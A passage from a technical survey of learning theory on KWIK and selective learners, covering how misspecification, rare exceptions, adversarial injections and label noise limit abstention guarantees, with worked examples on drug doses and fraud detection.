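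They also measure how much a set of queries amplifies deviations, by how large a linear function can get on the other inputs if it stays between −1 and 1 on the queried ones. In the temperature example, it can reach 199 with the first pair of readings and only 1 with the second. If λ is the smallest such maximum that q queries can achieve, no learner with q queries can guarantee errors below (1 + λ)D, and some learner can guarantee errors arbitrarily close to (1 + 2λ)D. A KWIK learner faces the same amplification but can't choose its inputs. If the environment first offers two readings 36 seconds apart, the learner has to use those or keep abstaining.

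Most supervised learning avoids the barrier because it aims for low average error. Lattimore and colleagues explain that when training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the average squared error after n examples is of order d/n + D², with no factor of d multiplying the approximation error. Large errors can still occur, but on inputs that rarely come up. An abstention guarantee must bound the error of every answer, even on inputs that an adversary selects, so averaging doesn't help.

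### Later work on the barrier

*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) lists a series of papers showing that the √d factor is optimal in the worst case for several versions of the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a noisy reward. The learner in these papers aims for low regret, which is the total reward it loses by not always picking the best option. Over T rounds the regret contains a term of order √d × D × T, so the learner may lose about √d × D per round for as long as it runs. The 2025 paper removes that term by making the stronger assumption that the deviation from linearity shrinks as an option's reward approaches the best one.

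The factor also limits learners that must identify good options with confidence. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) gives a guarantee for finding every option whose reward is within ε of the best. The guarantee holds only if D is less than a gap in the rewards divided by 2√d. With 100 features, D must be less than a twentieth of that gap.

Other researchers have looked for kinds of functions that amplify deviations less. In *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, Maran and Szepesvári (2026) recount that Dong and Yang improved on √d for sparse problems, and that Maran and other colleagues removed the factor for locally linear features. Their paper covers kernel methods, which can combine infinitely many features and use an "effective dimension" in place of d. In general, the amplification can be as large as the square root of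 the effective dimension. But if the features are sine and cosine waves on a line, and the method gives less weight to higher frequencies, the amplification grows only logarithmically as the method fits finer detail. For products of such kernels in m dimensions, it grows like a logarithm raised to the power 2m − 1.

Maran and Szepesvári attribute the improvement to localization: a deviation in one place mostly affects estimates nearby. With the two early temperature readings, by contrast, a small deviation in the first minute determined the prediction for the rest of the hour. Localization isn't guaranteed, and they also construct kernels whose amplification reaches the square root of the effective dimension and prove that no modest adjustment of the feature weights fixes this.

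Their logarithmic bounds assume that the data come from a fixed distribution, an assumption KWIK doesn't make. For a learner that chooses its own inputs, they divide the input space into regions and fit each one separately, splitting a region once it has enough data. Under further conditions on the kernel, the deviations then add only about D per round to the regret, up to logarithmic factors. This limits total regret but allows large errors on particular rounds, so a KWIK learner can't rely on it.

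The barrier also makes it harder to fix misspecification by adding hypotheses until one fits. Adding features usually reduces D but increases d. Going from 100 features to 400 doubles √d, so the worst-case guarantee improves only if D falls by more than half. Maran and Szepesvári point out that a more complex model can therefore perform worse even with unlimited data, which rules out overfitting.

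### When nobody knows D

The midpoint rule uses D to decide which hypotheses to delete and how much disagreement to accept, so it needs a value for D. If the value is too small, the learner may delete the closest hypothesis, as ordinary enumeration does in the blood-pressure example, where it in effect assumes D = 0. If the value is too large, the learner rarely abstains, but its accuracy guarantee is weak. Labels can show that D is at least a certain size, when no hypothesis fits all of them more closely, but they can't set an upper limit on D, because the true function may deviate further on an input the learner hasn't seen. For example, some line always fits two temperature readings exactly, so they are compatible with any D from zero up.

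*Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification* (Réda, Tirinzoni and Degenne, 2021) proves how much this ignorance increases the number of samples needed in a related problem. A learner samples noisy rewards from K options, such as candidate drugs, and must name the m best with error probability at most δ. The rewards are linear in known features, apart from deviations no larger than a known cap. Before it stops, the learner needs enough evidence against every set of rewards, within the cap, that would put one of the other options among the m best.

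A higher cap on how far the rewards can deviate from linearity allows more possibilities, so the learner needs more samples. The minimum number of samples depends on the cap, not on the actual deviation. Even if the rewards turn out to be perfectly linear, a learner that must be correct under a high cap can't stop early. Once the cap passes a certain value, at most the difference between the highest and lowest average reward, the features no longer reduce the minimum. Réda and colleagues conclude that knowing a problem is misspecified, without having a cap, is the same as knowing nothing about its structure.

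The same conclusion holds for KWIK learning. Suppose a learner must keep its errors below a fixed amount, say 5 points of blood pressure, with no cap on D. The true function could then take any value on a new input, whatever the earlier labels were. The learner can safely answer only on inputs whose labels it has already seen, so it reduces to the memorization algorithm.

A learner can still guarantee an error bound that scales with D, whatever the value of D. For a finite class, it can record each hypothesis's largest error so far and form an interval around that hypothesis's new prediction, extending 4 times that error plus ε on each side. If all the intervals share a point, the learner predicts that point, and otherwise it abstains. The closest hypothesis is never off by more than D, so the learner's answer is within 4D + ε of that hypothesis's prediction and within 5D + ε of the truth.

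The number of abstentions is also bounded. If the intervals share no point, two of them don't overlap, so one of those two hypotheses' predictions must miss the label by more than ε plus twice that hypothesis's previous largest miss. If all labels and predictions lie in a range of width R, this can happen to each hypothesis at most log₂(1 + R/ε) times, so the learner abstains at most |H| log₂(1 + R/ε) times.

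This learner doesn't need to know D, but its user needs D to judge whether the answers are accurate enough. Without D, a doctor who needs to know a drug's effect to within 5 points can't tell whether an answer guaranteed to within 5D + ε is good enough.

Regret guarantees for an unknown D are of the same kind. *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) gives an algorithm for a bandit problem with changing losses. The algorithm doesn't need to know D in advance, and its regret over T rounds is at most of order d²√T + √d × D × T, up to logarithmic factors. Réda and colleagues say that such results don't contradict theirs. The bound rises with the actual deviation, and the algorithm never has to certify that any particular choice is right.

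Relying on linearity can hurt regret algorithms too. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that any algorithm with optimal regret on perfectly linear problems will keep losing reward at a constant rate on some problem where only a few options deviate from linearity. The paper's algorithm first samples some of the options to test whether the rewards look linear, and ignores the features if they don't. This works when the deviations are spread over many options, but a sample can easily miss a deviation that affects only a few.

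## When a hypothesis is right except on a few inputs: mistakes become unavoidable

The approximation error D is of little use with yes-or-no labels, so Zhang and Chaudhuri count the inputs on which a hypothesis is wrong. Under their l-bias assumption, some hypothesis in H is wrong on at most l inputs, but the learner doesn't know which hypothesis or which inputs.

They are also more lenient than KWIK. The learner sees the true label after every round and is allowed up to k mistakes, an idea from Sayedi and colleagues.

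### One rule and a few exceptions

Suppose H contains a single rule, which labels every credit-card transaction legitimate. Transactions arrive without end, and at most l of them are fraudulent. If l were zero, the learner could follow the rule and never make a mistake or abstain. But when l is 1 or more, Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that no learner with a finite limit on its abstentions can guarantee fewer than l mistakes.

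Their proof describes an adversary that never repeats an input and chooses each label after seeing the learner's output. If the learner abstains, the adversary confirms the rule by revealing the label "legitimate". If the learner answers "legitimate", the adversary contradicts it with "fraudulent", which uses up one exception. If the learner answers "fraudulent", the adversary reveals "legitimate", which is a mistake for the learner and uses up no exception. With l = 2, a run might go like this:

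| Transaction | Learner's output | True label | Exceptions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | ⊥ | legitimate | 2 |
| 501 | legitimate | fraudulent | 1 |
| 502 to 9,000 | ⊥ | legitimate | 1 |
| 9,001 | legitimate | fraudulent | 0 |
| 9,002 onward | legitimate | legitimate | 0 |

Every answer the learner gives is a mistake until it has made l mistakes. A learner with a finite limit on abstentions has to keep answering, so it eventually makes all l. A learner guaranteed to make fewer than l mistakes has to abstain forever once it reaches its mistake limit.

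Caution doesn't prevent mistakes, because any new input can be an exception. Even after 9,000 legitimate transactions, the next one can be fraudulent. Adding hypotheses to H doesn't help either, since the adversary can pick any one of them and make exceptions to it in the same way. Limiting the number of possible inputs would help, because the memorization algorithm could then learn every label.

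For a single rule, l mistakes are also enough, because a learner that always follows the rule makes at most l mistakes and never abstains. But this depends on seeing the label after each answer, which a KWIK learner never does.

### Randomising and infinite classes

Zhang and Chaudhuri show that a learner can't escape the adversary's strategy by randomising, even though that strategy depends on knowing what the learner will do. In their randomised version, the learner assigns a probability to each of its three possible outputs, and the budget k limits its expected number of mistakes. The adversary sees these probabilities before it picks the label.

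Suppose l = 2 and the learner is allowed at most one expected mistake. The adversary contradicts the rule only when the learner answers "legitimate" with probability above one half. Two such rounds would produce more than one expected mistake, so there can be at most one. On all other rounds the label is "legitimate", so any probability the learner puts on "fraudulent" adds to its expected mistakes. That probability can exceed one quarter on at most three of these rounds. On every remaining round, the learner abstains with probability at least one quarter, so the expected number of abstentions grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

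Some infinite classes force even more mistakes. The number depends on the Littlestone dimension, d, which is the worst-case number of mistakes for the best deterministic learner when it can never abstain and the true function is in the class. Zhang and Chaudhuri's example, in terms of transactions, is the class of all rules that label at most d transactions fraudulent and the rest legitimate. With l exceptions allowed, any d + l transactions can be fraudulent, and the same adversary forces d + l mistakes. This class forces d mistakes even under realizability, and each exception adds one more.

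### How many abstentions a budget of mistakes saves

Once the budget k is at least l, a learner with a finite class can limit its abstentions. Zhang and Chaudhuri achieve this by enlarging the class H to H_l, the set of all functions that differ from some member of H on at most l inputs. Under l-bias, the true function is in H_l, so realizability holds for the enlarged class.

Their learner answers when all the surviving functions in H_l agree. When they disagree, it considers each of its three possible outputs and works out how many more costly rounds, meaning mistakes and abstentions, an adversary could force afterwards. It then picks the output with the smallest number. The total number of costly rounds is at most

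$$e\,(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1-l)}$$

The proof counts sequences of labels. If an adversary can force t costly rounds, then H_l must be able to produce at least as many different label sequences as there are ways to choose at most k + 1 of the t rounds. But a sequence from H_l consists of the labels from one member of H, changed on at most l rounds. If $\binom{t}{\le m}$ is the number of ways to choose at most m of t rounds, this gives

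$$\binom{t}{\le k+1} \;\le\; |H|\,\binom{t}{\le l}$$

As t increases, the left side grows like t^(k+1) and the right side like t^l. When k is at least l, the left side eventually exceeds the right, which limits t. When k is less than l, the inequality holds for every t and so doesn't limit it, as we would expect from the adversary's strategy.

With 1,000 hypotheses, l = 2 and a budget of two mistakes, the formula gives e × 3 × 1,000, or about 8,155 costly rounds. With a budget of four, it gives e × 5 × 10, or about 136. The formula is a convenient overestimate, and solving the inequality directly gives smaller limits.

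| Mistakes allowed | Limit if the true function is in H | Limit with two exceptions, by the formula | Limit with two exceptions, by the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | none | none |
| 1 | 44 | none | none |
| 2 | 18 | 8,155 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 12 | 344 | 110 |
| 4 | 10 | 136 | 40 |

The 999 in the first row is enumeration's limit of |H| − 1 abstentions. When the hypothesis is wrong on two inputs, no limit exists unless the learner is allowed two mistakes, and the limit is then 3,000, about three times as high. Allowing two more mistakes lowers it to 40.

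The optimal learner is hard to run because it must compute how many rounds an adversary could force, which is probably intractable. *A Potential-based Framework for Online Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, a short companion paper by Zhang and Chaudhuri, gives a practical alternative whose limit comes from the same inequality. Each hypothesis gets a weight that falls as it makes mistakes and reaches zero once it has made more than l. The learner answers when the weight behind one label is small enough, and otherwise abstains.

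Both learners need to know l, but they can't get an upper limit on it from labels, for the same reason that they can't get one on D. Setting l too high is a problem here because the learners must then be allowed at least that many mistakes.

### What happens to a promise of zero mistakes

A single exceptional input breaks KWIK's guarantee. When l = 1 and new inputs never run out, a learner can guarantee that it makes no mistakes or that it eventually stops abstaining, but not both. This holds no matter how simple the hypothesis class is or how much feedback the learner gets.

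Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. Under l-bias, no finite period of abstention is long enough, because the adversary can save its exceptions until the learner starts to answer. A budget limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen or how much harm they do. That may be acceptable for detecting credit-card fraud, where a bank can absorb a few missed cases, but it is much less useful for a self-driving car, where the first mistake may be fatal.

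However, the theorems describe the worst case, in which the exceptions fall exactly on the inputs the learner decides to answer. If inputs arrived at random and exceptions were rare, a learner that followed the best hypothesis would usually be right. Later researchers have therefore studied adversaries that control only some of the inputs.

### When an adversary inserts some of the inputs

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution, such as patients arriving at a clinic. An adversary can insert any number of its own inputs, and nobody tells the learner which ones they are. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the adversary did not insert the input. The learner sees the true label after every round.

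This change makes a large difference for threshold rules on the numbers between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many such rules, and an adversary that picks every input can always choose a number between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive. A learner that never abstains then errs every time, and a KWIK learner abstains forever.

In Goel and colleagues' setting, the rule of agreement makes no mistakes on thresholds and wrongly abstains at most about 2 log T times on average over T rounds. It abstains on a natural input only if that input falls in the gap between the known negatives and positives. Among n natural inputs, only the closest one on each side of the threshold could have fallen in the gap if it arrived last. Each of the n is equally likely to arrive last, so the chance of abstaining on the last one is at most 2/n. Inserted inputs can only narrow the gap, so they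 don't raise this chance. Over a million rounds, the rule wrongly abstains fewer than 30 times on average.

For most other classes, the rule of agreement abstains too often, and the learner has to risk some mistakes. Suppose positive inputs can form two separate intervals, but natural inputs almost never fall in the second one. The rule of agreement keeps abstaining in case a new input belongs to the second interval. Goel and colleagues instead propose answering "positive" between two known positives and "negative" between two known negatives. Each mistake then reveals a new interval, so the learner can make only a few mistakes.

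This idea extends to any class with a finite VC dimension v, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The learner must know the distribution of natural inputs, which it uses to measure how much uncertainty would remain in the version space after each possible label for the current input. If a lot would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so that a mistake removes a large share of it. On average, this learner makes on the order of v² log T mistakes and at most 6v wrongful abstentions.

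*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer version of the method that reduces the number of mistakes to the order of v log T. With v = 10 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, this version guarantees at most about 480 mistakes and, on average, no more than two wrongful abstentions.

### The trade-off when the distribution is unknown

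A learner that doesn't know the distribution does much worse. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that, for some class with v = 1, such a learner must make on the order of √T mistakes and wrongful abstentions combined.

For a million rounds, the construction uses about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. Each block draws its inputs at random from about 1,000 candidates, exactly one of which is positive. Until that one appears, answering "negative" has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Only one block is natural, and the learner can't tell which, so abstaining also has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting against it. Whatever the learner does, it loses about a thousandth of a point per round on average, which adds up to roughly 1,000 points over a million rounds.

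Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, give the first algorithm that handles every class of finite VC dimension v without knowing the distribution, though the adversary must fix its insertions in advance. For any α between 0 and 1/3, the algorithm makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and, up to factors of v and log T, T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions. It runs a separate learner for each small set of rounds that might be entirely natural. At least one of these learners has only natural inputs, and the algorithm combines all the learners' answers by voting.

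They also prove a lower bound. For some class with v = 1 and any α between 0 and 1, every learner faces an adversary that causes at least T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 wrongful abstentions on average. When α = 0, this means that a learner averaging fewer than 1/32 mistakes over the whole run can end up abstaining on half of all rounds, always on natural inputs. The bound does not apply to thresholds, which also have v = 1, so the tradeoff depends on the class and not only on v.

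Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap between these two results with an algorithm that makes on the order of T^α mistakes and vT^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, and proved that no algorithm can do better for every class. If mistakes are held to about 100 over a million rounds, Yu and Blanchard's algorithm wrongly abstains about 215,000 times and the newer one about 10,000 times, ignoring constants, logarithms and v.

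### What these results assume about the labels

Zhang and Chaudhuri allow up to l labels to contradict the best hypothesis. In the four papers on inserted inputs, the adversaries choose inputs but can't change the labels, which always come from one function in the class. Goel and colleagues say explicitly that their setting remains realizable after the insertions.

The proofs rely on the true function being in the class. In Blanchard and colleagues' proof for a known distribution, the measure of uncertainty can't fall below 1 while the true function is in the version space. Each mistake reduces the measure by at least a quarter, so the number of mistakes is limited. If the true function is outside the class, the version space may become empty and the measure may drop to zero, so the argument no longer limits the number of mistakes.

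If the number of exceptions is known, the learner can use H_l instead of H, because H_l has a finite VC dimension whenever H does. That dimension is larger, so the guarantee allows more errors. This method doesn't work when the number of exceptions has no limit.

Heinzler's master's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), adds random label noise to Goel and colleagues' clean-label setting. With noise, the learner can no longer discard a hypothesis just because a single label contradicts it. The analysis covers only thresholds and still assumes that the true function is one of them.

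## Label noise and the collapse of the version space

As noted earlier, a single flipped label is enough to make enumeration delete the true function, even when H contains it. If chance flips each observed label independently with probability ν, the true function survives n labels with probability

$$(1-\nu)^n$$

| Noise rate ν | After 10 labels | After 100 labels | After 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
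| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | less than one in a billion |

Here n counts only the labels that the learner receives. A KWIK learner receives few labels, but they may be unusually noisy. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, call most active-learning strategies "noise seeking" because they tend to request labels near the border between two classes, where labels are often least reliable. A KWIK learner gets its labels where its hypotheses disagree, which is often the same region. If 10 percent of the labels there are wrong, the true function has less than an even chance of remaining in the version space after seven labels.

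### Wrong answers first, an empty version space later

This example uses the same ten doses and 11 threshold rules, where rule t labels every dose from t up as positive. The drug now helps at every dose from 6 up, so the true rule, t = 6, is in the class, but the first label the learner sees is wrong.

| Dose | True label | Learner's output | Label seen | Thresholds left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
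| 3 | − | ⊥ | + (flipped) | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | − | + | none | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | − | ⊥ | − | 3 |
| 5 | − | + | none | 3 |

The flipped label immediately removes the correct rule, t = 6. The label for dose 2 is correct, but it only narrows the remaining rules to t = 3, which is wrong on doses 3, 4 and 5. The learner no longer abstains on any dose, and its one remaining rule fits both labels it has seen.

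This is the first stage of collapse. The version space no longer contains the true hypothesis, and the remaining hypotheses agree on wrong answers. In the second stage, another label contradicts those hypotheses too, leaving the version space empty. Here, a correct label for dose 3, 4 or 5 would empty it. But when there are only two possible labels, a KWIK learner never observes a label that contradicts every remaining hypothesis, so it stays in the first stage.

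A learner that sees a label after every round leaves the first stage quickly, because its first unanimous wrong answer empties the version space if the next label is correct. For a batch learner, the length of the first stage depends on how wrong the surviving rule is. If the rule errs on a small share e of inputs, a share of roughly e + ν of new labels contradicts it. When all doses are equally common, the rule t = 3 survives about three more labels on average. A rule that errs on one input in a thousand survives about 90 when ν is 1 percent, nearly as long as the true rule would. An empty version space is the better of the two failures because it shows that something is wrong.

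### Early repairs

Koriche and Quinqueton (2003) explain in *Robust k-DNF Learning via Inductive Belief Merging* that Mitchell's original program stored only two boundary sets to avoid listing every surviving rule. One set holds the most specific surviving rules, which label the fewest inputs positive, and the other holds the most general. For thresholds, these are the highest and lowest surviving t. A positive label can lower the highest t, and a negative label can raise the lowest. When the two cross, no rule survives.

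*A Generalized Version Space Learning Algorithm for Noisy and Uncertain Data* (Hong and Tseng, 1997) reports that Mitchell proposed handling wrong data with multiple version spaces. One holds the rules that contradict no label, the next holds those that contradict at most one, and so on. Suppose the learner has seen four labels: the flipped positive on dose 3, and correct ones for doses 2, 4 and 7. No threshold fits all four labels. The thresholds t = 3, 5, 6 and 7 each contradict only one label, and the true rule is among them. A learner that answers only when these four rules agree is right on six doses and abstains on doses 3 to 6.

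With four correct labels, ordinary enumeration would abstain on only two doses, 5 and 6. The learner that allows for one bad label abstains on seven of the ten doses, because eight thresholds, from 4 to 11, contradict at most one label. It keeps all eight because the data cannot rule out a bad label, even when every label is correct.

In *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency*, Hirsh addressed the narrower problem of data with bounded inconsistency, where a small change to the description of any bad example would make it a good one, as when a nurse writes down a dose slightly wrong. The learner keeps rules that miss each example by only a small amount, rather than requiring an exact fit.

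An allowance that is too small can turn a visible failure back into a silent one. In the four-label example, the positive label recorded at dose 3 would be correct at dose 6, so the learner has to allow for an error of three doses. If it does, t = 2 to 6 survive, and the learner abstains on doses 2 to 5 and is right on the rest. With no allowance, the version space is empty, so the failure is visible. If the learner allows for an error of only one dose, only t = 4 survives, so the learner never abstains and is wrong on doses 4 and 5.

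Koriche and Quinqueton raise the related objection that someone has to supply the set of alternatives for each example, and a poor choice can still leave the version space empty. The number of version spaces to track may also grow exponentially. With three possible readings of each example, 20 examples have about 3.5 billion combinations. Even without noise, boundary sets can be exponentially large or infinite, and *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (1997) replaces them with a direct check of whether any rule in the class fits the data.

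Hong and Tseng limit the computation by keeping only a fixed number of the best-fitting rules at each boundary. Their method needs no bound on the errors. On a standard set of 150 iris flowers, it classified 96 percent correctly on average, the same as Hirsh's method. But they note that the rules it outputs may not be the best-fitting ones in the class. An average accuracy of 96 percent also doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

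Koriche and Quinqueton's method keeps the rules closest to the data, measured by how many terms must be added or deleted to make a rule fit each example. Some rule is always closest, so this version space is never empty. But when some rule fits every label, this version space is the same as the ordinary one, so it does not prevent the first stage of collapse, in which t = 3 fits all the labels and is wrong. To guard against that stage, a learner has to keep contradicted rules even before it has any evidence of a bad label.

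### Certifying answers against a budget of bad labels

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) turns this precaution into a guarantee. In a poisoning attack, an adversary tampers with the training data, perhaps to cause an error on one input. The paper's learner outputs a label and a number η. The label is correct as long as the true function is in H and the adversary has corrupted at most a share η of the training examples. Earlier defences certified only that an attack could not have changed the prediction. This is a much weaker property, since even a classifier that always outputs "negative" has it.

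The learner considers all hypotheses that contradict at most a share η of the training labels. It answers on an input if they agree there, and reports the largest η for which they do. The proof is the enumeration proof, except that hypotheses may contradict some labels. If the clean labels come from h\* and at most a share η of the training labels are corrupted, h\* contradicts at most that share, so it is among the hypotheses that agree and the answer matches h\*.

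The learner can find η without listing the hypotheses. For each possible label of the new input, it finds the smallest number of training labels that a hypothesis predicting that label must contradict. It then predicts the label with the smaller count, and this prediction holds if the number of wrong training labels is less than the larger count. Suppose the learner has one label for each of the ten doses, and the label on dose 3 is again wrong.

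| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded label | − | − | + | − | − | + | + | + | + | + |
| Learner's answer | − | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + | + |
| Bad labels the answer can withstand | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

All ten of the learner's answers are correct, including the one on dose 3, which contradicts the recorded label. To guard against two wrong labels, a user would treat the answers on doses 3 to 6 as abstentions.

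A cleverer adversary would have flipped the label on dose 4. Then t = 6 and t = 4 each contradict one label, and the data look exactly as they would if t = 4 were true and the label on dose 5 had been flipped. Any answer on dose 4 or 5 would be wrong in one of these two cases, so a learner that guards against one bad label has to abstain on both. Balcan and colleagues prove that, in general, an adversary with budget η can force an abstention on any input where h\* disagrees with some hypothesis that differs from it on at most 2η of the training examples. On all other inputs, their learner answers regardless of what the adversary does.

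The share of inputs that can still be answered confidently depends on the hypothesis class. For linear classifiers in nine dimensions, with inputs spread uniformly over a ball, they calculate that 1 percent poisoned data and a large training set still allow confident answers on over 80 percent of inputs. The share of inputs not covered by the formula grows with the square root of the dimension, and beyond about 230 dimensions the formula gives no guarantee for any input.

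A proportional budget also handles random noise well. With 1,000 labels and 1 percent noise, the chance that every label is correct is about 1 in 23,000, but the chance that more than 2 percent are wrong is below 1 in 500. As the number of labels grows, ordinary elimination becomes more likely to discard the correct hypothesis, while a learner whose budget exceeds the noise rate becomes less likely to do so.

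A KWIK learner can use a budget too, by deleting a rule only after b + 1 contradictions. With two possible labels, every abstention contradicts at least one surviving rule, so the learner abstains at most (b + 1)|H| − 1 times. For the 11 thresholds, raising b from 0 to 1 raises this limit from 10 to 21. At 1 percent noise, it also raises the lower bound on the chance that the true rule survives the run from 90 percent to 98 percent. The argument fails for large classes because the limit grows with the number of rules. With 1,000 rules, the expected number of flips over that many abstentions exceeds b for every choice of b.

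None of this relaxes the assumption about H. In the earlier example, the drug helps only at doses 4 to 7, which no threshold describes. Suppose the learner has all ten labels and every one is correct. The best threshold, t = 4, contradicts three of them, and the best threshold that labels dose 9 negative contradicts four. The learner therefore recommends dose 9 and certifies that the answer is right if at most three labels are bad. No labels are bad, but the dose is toxic, and the training data contain its correct label. In effect, the learner has treated the misfit of its class as label corruption. A user who trusted that at most two labels were bad could have caught this, because every threshold contradicts at least three.

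Balcan and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee for when the class does not contain the true function. The answer then matches every hypothesis whose error on the clean data is below a level the user supplies, so it is wrong if all of those hypotheses are wrong.

### Labels as coin flips

Li and colleagues instead handle noise by letting hypotheses output probabilities. If a dose is harmless and the noise rate ν is 1 percent, the right hypothesis assigns probability 0.01 to a positive label. A flipped label is then unlikely but does not contradict that hypothesis, and the learner's task is to estimate the probability of a positive label.

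For a single input, this is the coin learner described earlier. Its limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of T independent tosses strays from the coin's true bias p:

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| > \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for T gives the earlier limit, which is 185 tosses for ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence. Raising the confidence to 99 percent takes only 265 tosses, but reducing ε to 0.01 at 95 percent confidence takes 18,445.

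Abstentions add up when there are many inputs. Ten doses with nothing in common need ten coin learners. Each learner gets a tenth of the permitted failure probability and so needs 300 abstentions, for a total of 3,000. Without noise, ten labels would have been enough. For linear functions of d variables, noise raises the limit on abstentions from d to the order of d³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues left open whether any general method converts a noise-free KWIK algorithm into one that tolerates noise.

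The learner keeps a running score for each hypothesis instead of deleting hypotheses immediately. When two hypotheses' predicted probabilities differ by more than ε, the learner abstains, observes a label and adds each prediction's squared error to that hypothesis's total. After enough disagreements, it drops the hypothesis with the higher total. The formula for the required number of disagreements gives 3,276 for ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence. When the predictions differ by less than ε, the learner outputs their midpoint.

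This proof again relies on realizability, because it assumes that one of the two hypotheses is close to the true probability on every input. Suppose instead that one always predicts 0.2, the other always predicts 0.6, and the true probability is 0.9. The scores will almost certainly favour the second hypothesis, and from then on the learner will predict 0.6 without abstaining, with an error of 0.3 each time.

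The coin learner assumes that there is only one coin. Say a drug helps 90 percent of younger patients and 30 percent of older ones, and the learner doesn't record age. If it sees equal numbers of both, its estimate settles near 60 percent. KWIK lets the environment choose the inputs, so the next thousand patients may all be older, and the learner will predict 60 percent for each of them even though the drug helps only 30 percent. This can happen even when every label is accurate, because the error comes from assuming that the probability is the same for everyone.

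### Fresh noise and systematic error

Averaging labels works when their errors are independent. A tired annotator who mislabels one case in a hundred at random makes independent errors, and a majority vote over three such labels for the same case is wrong only about three times in 10,000. Averaging does not correct the errors of an annotator with a mistaken belief, because that annotator makes the same error every time.

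Suppose the annotator believes that the drug helps from dose 3 up, but the true threshold is 6. Every label fits t = 3, so the version space shrinks toward the annotator's rule and never becomes empty. A coin learner that asks about dose 4 gets 185 positive labels in a row and estimates a probability of 1, though the right answer is 0. With 18,445 labels, it would reach the same estimate with a tighter margin. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but p is now the probability that this annotator says "positive".

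A budget for bad labels helps only if it covers all the bad labels. With one label per dose, the annotator gets three of the ten wrong. The learner of Balcan and colleagues labels dose 4 positive and certifies that this is correct if at most one label is bad. The answer is wrong, but this doesn't violate the guarantee because three labels were bad.

Asking the same annotator about the same input twice gives an estimate of fresh noise, because independent 1 percent errors make the two labels differ about 2 percent of the time. Repeating the question never reveals a systematic error. A second annotator can reveal it, but only on inputs where the two don't share the mistake, and people who learned from the same manual may share many. If the annotator is wrong about only a few inputs, the labels there look like the exceptions that l-bias allows, and the labels alone can't show whether the annotator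 or the rule is wrong.

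## Agreeing with the best available hypothesis instead of being right

Even when every hypothesis in H is wrong somewhere, one of them has the lowest true error, and a learner can aim to agree with that one. Wiener and El-Yaniv call a learner pointwise competitive if every answer it gives matches that of this best hypothesis. When the true function is in H and the labels are clean, agreeing with the best hypothesis means being right, and their 2010 strategy achieved this. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) extended that strategy to noisy labels and misspecified classes, and their 2015 paper developed it further.

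### The low-error selective strategy

The learner starts with m labelled examples, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and takes three steps.

1. Find ĥ, a hypothesis with the lowest training error, which is the share of training labels it gets wrong.
2. Keep every hypothesis whose training error is within a margin 2σ of ĥ's.
3. On a new input, output the label that all the kept hypotheses give, and abstain if any two of them disagree.

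The margin depends on the number of examples, the permitted failure probability δ and the VC dimension v of the class:

$$2\sigma = 4\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\Big(v \ln\frac{2em}{v} + \ln\frac{8}{\delta}\Big)}$$

The set of kept hypotheses always contains ĥ, so it can't become empty as a version space can.

The margin comes from a standard result about random samples. With high probability, the training error of every hypothesis in H is within σ of its true error. Write R for true error, R̂ for training error and b for the best hypothesis in the class. Then

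$$\hat R(b) \;\le\; R(b) + \sigma \;\le\; R(\hat h) + \sigma \;\le\; \hat R(\hat h) + 2\sigma$$

The first and last steps use the result about samples, and the middle one holds because no hypothesis has a lower true error than b. So b is within the margin and the learner keeps it. Wherever the kept hypotheses all agree, they agree with b, so the learner is pointwise competitive with probability at least 1 − δ.

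In the noise-free proof, h\* survives only if it was in H at the start. Here b is in H by definition, so this proof needs no assumption about the true function. But it needs random examples, because σ limits the gap between training error and true error only for a random sample. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a KWIK learner, whose environment picks the inputs.

### What the guarantee permits

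Suppose again that a drug helps only at doses 4 to 7 and that H contains the 11 threshold rules. All ten doses are equally common, every training label is correct, and δ = 0.05. The best rule, t = 4, is wrong on doses 8, 9 and 10, so its error is 30 percent. The next best are t = 3, 5 and 11, with 40 percent each. The table shows how the strategy typically behaves as the number of training examples grows.

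| Training examples | Margin, in percentage points | Thresholds kept | Doses answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66 | all 11 | none |
| 10,000 | 23 | 2 to 6, 10 and 11 | 1 |
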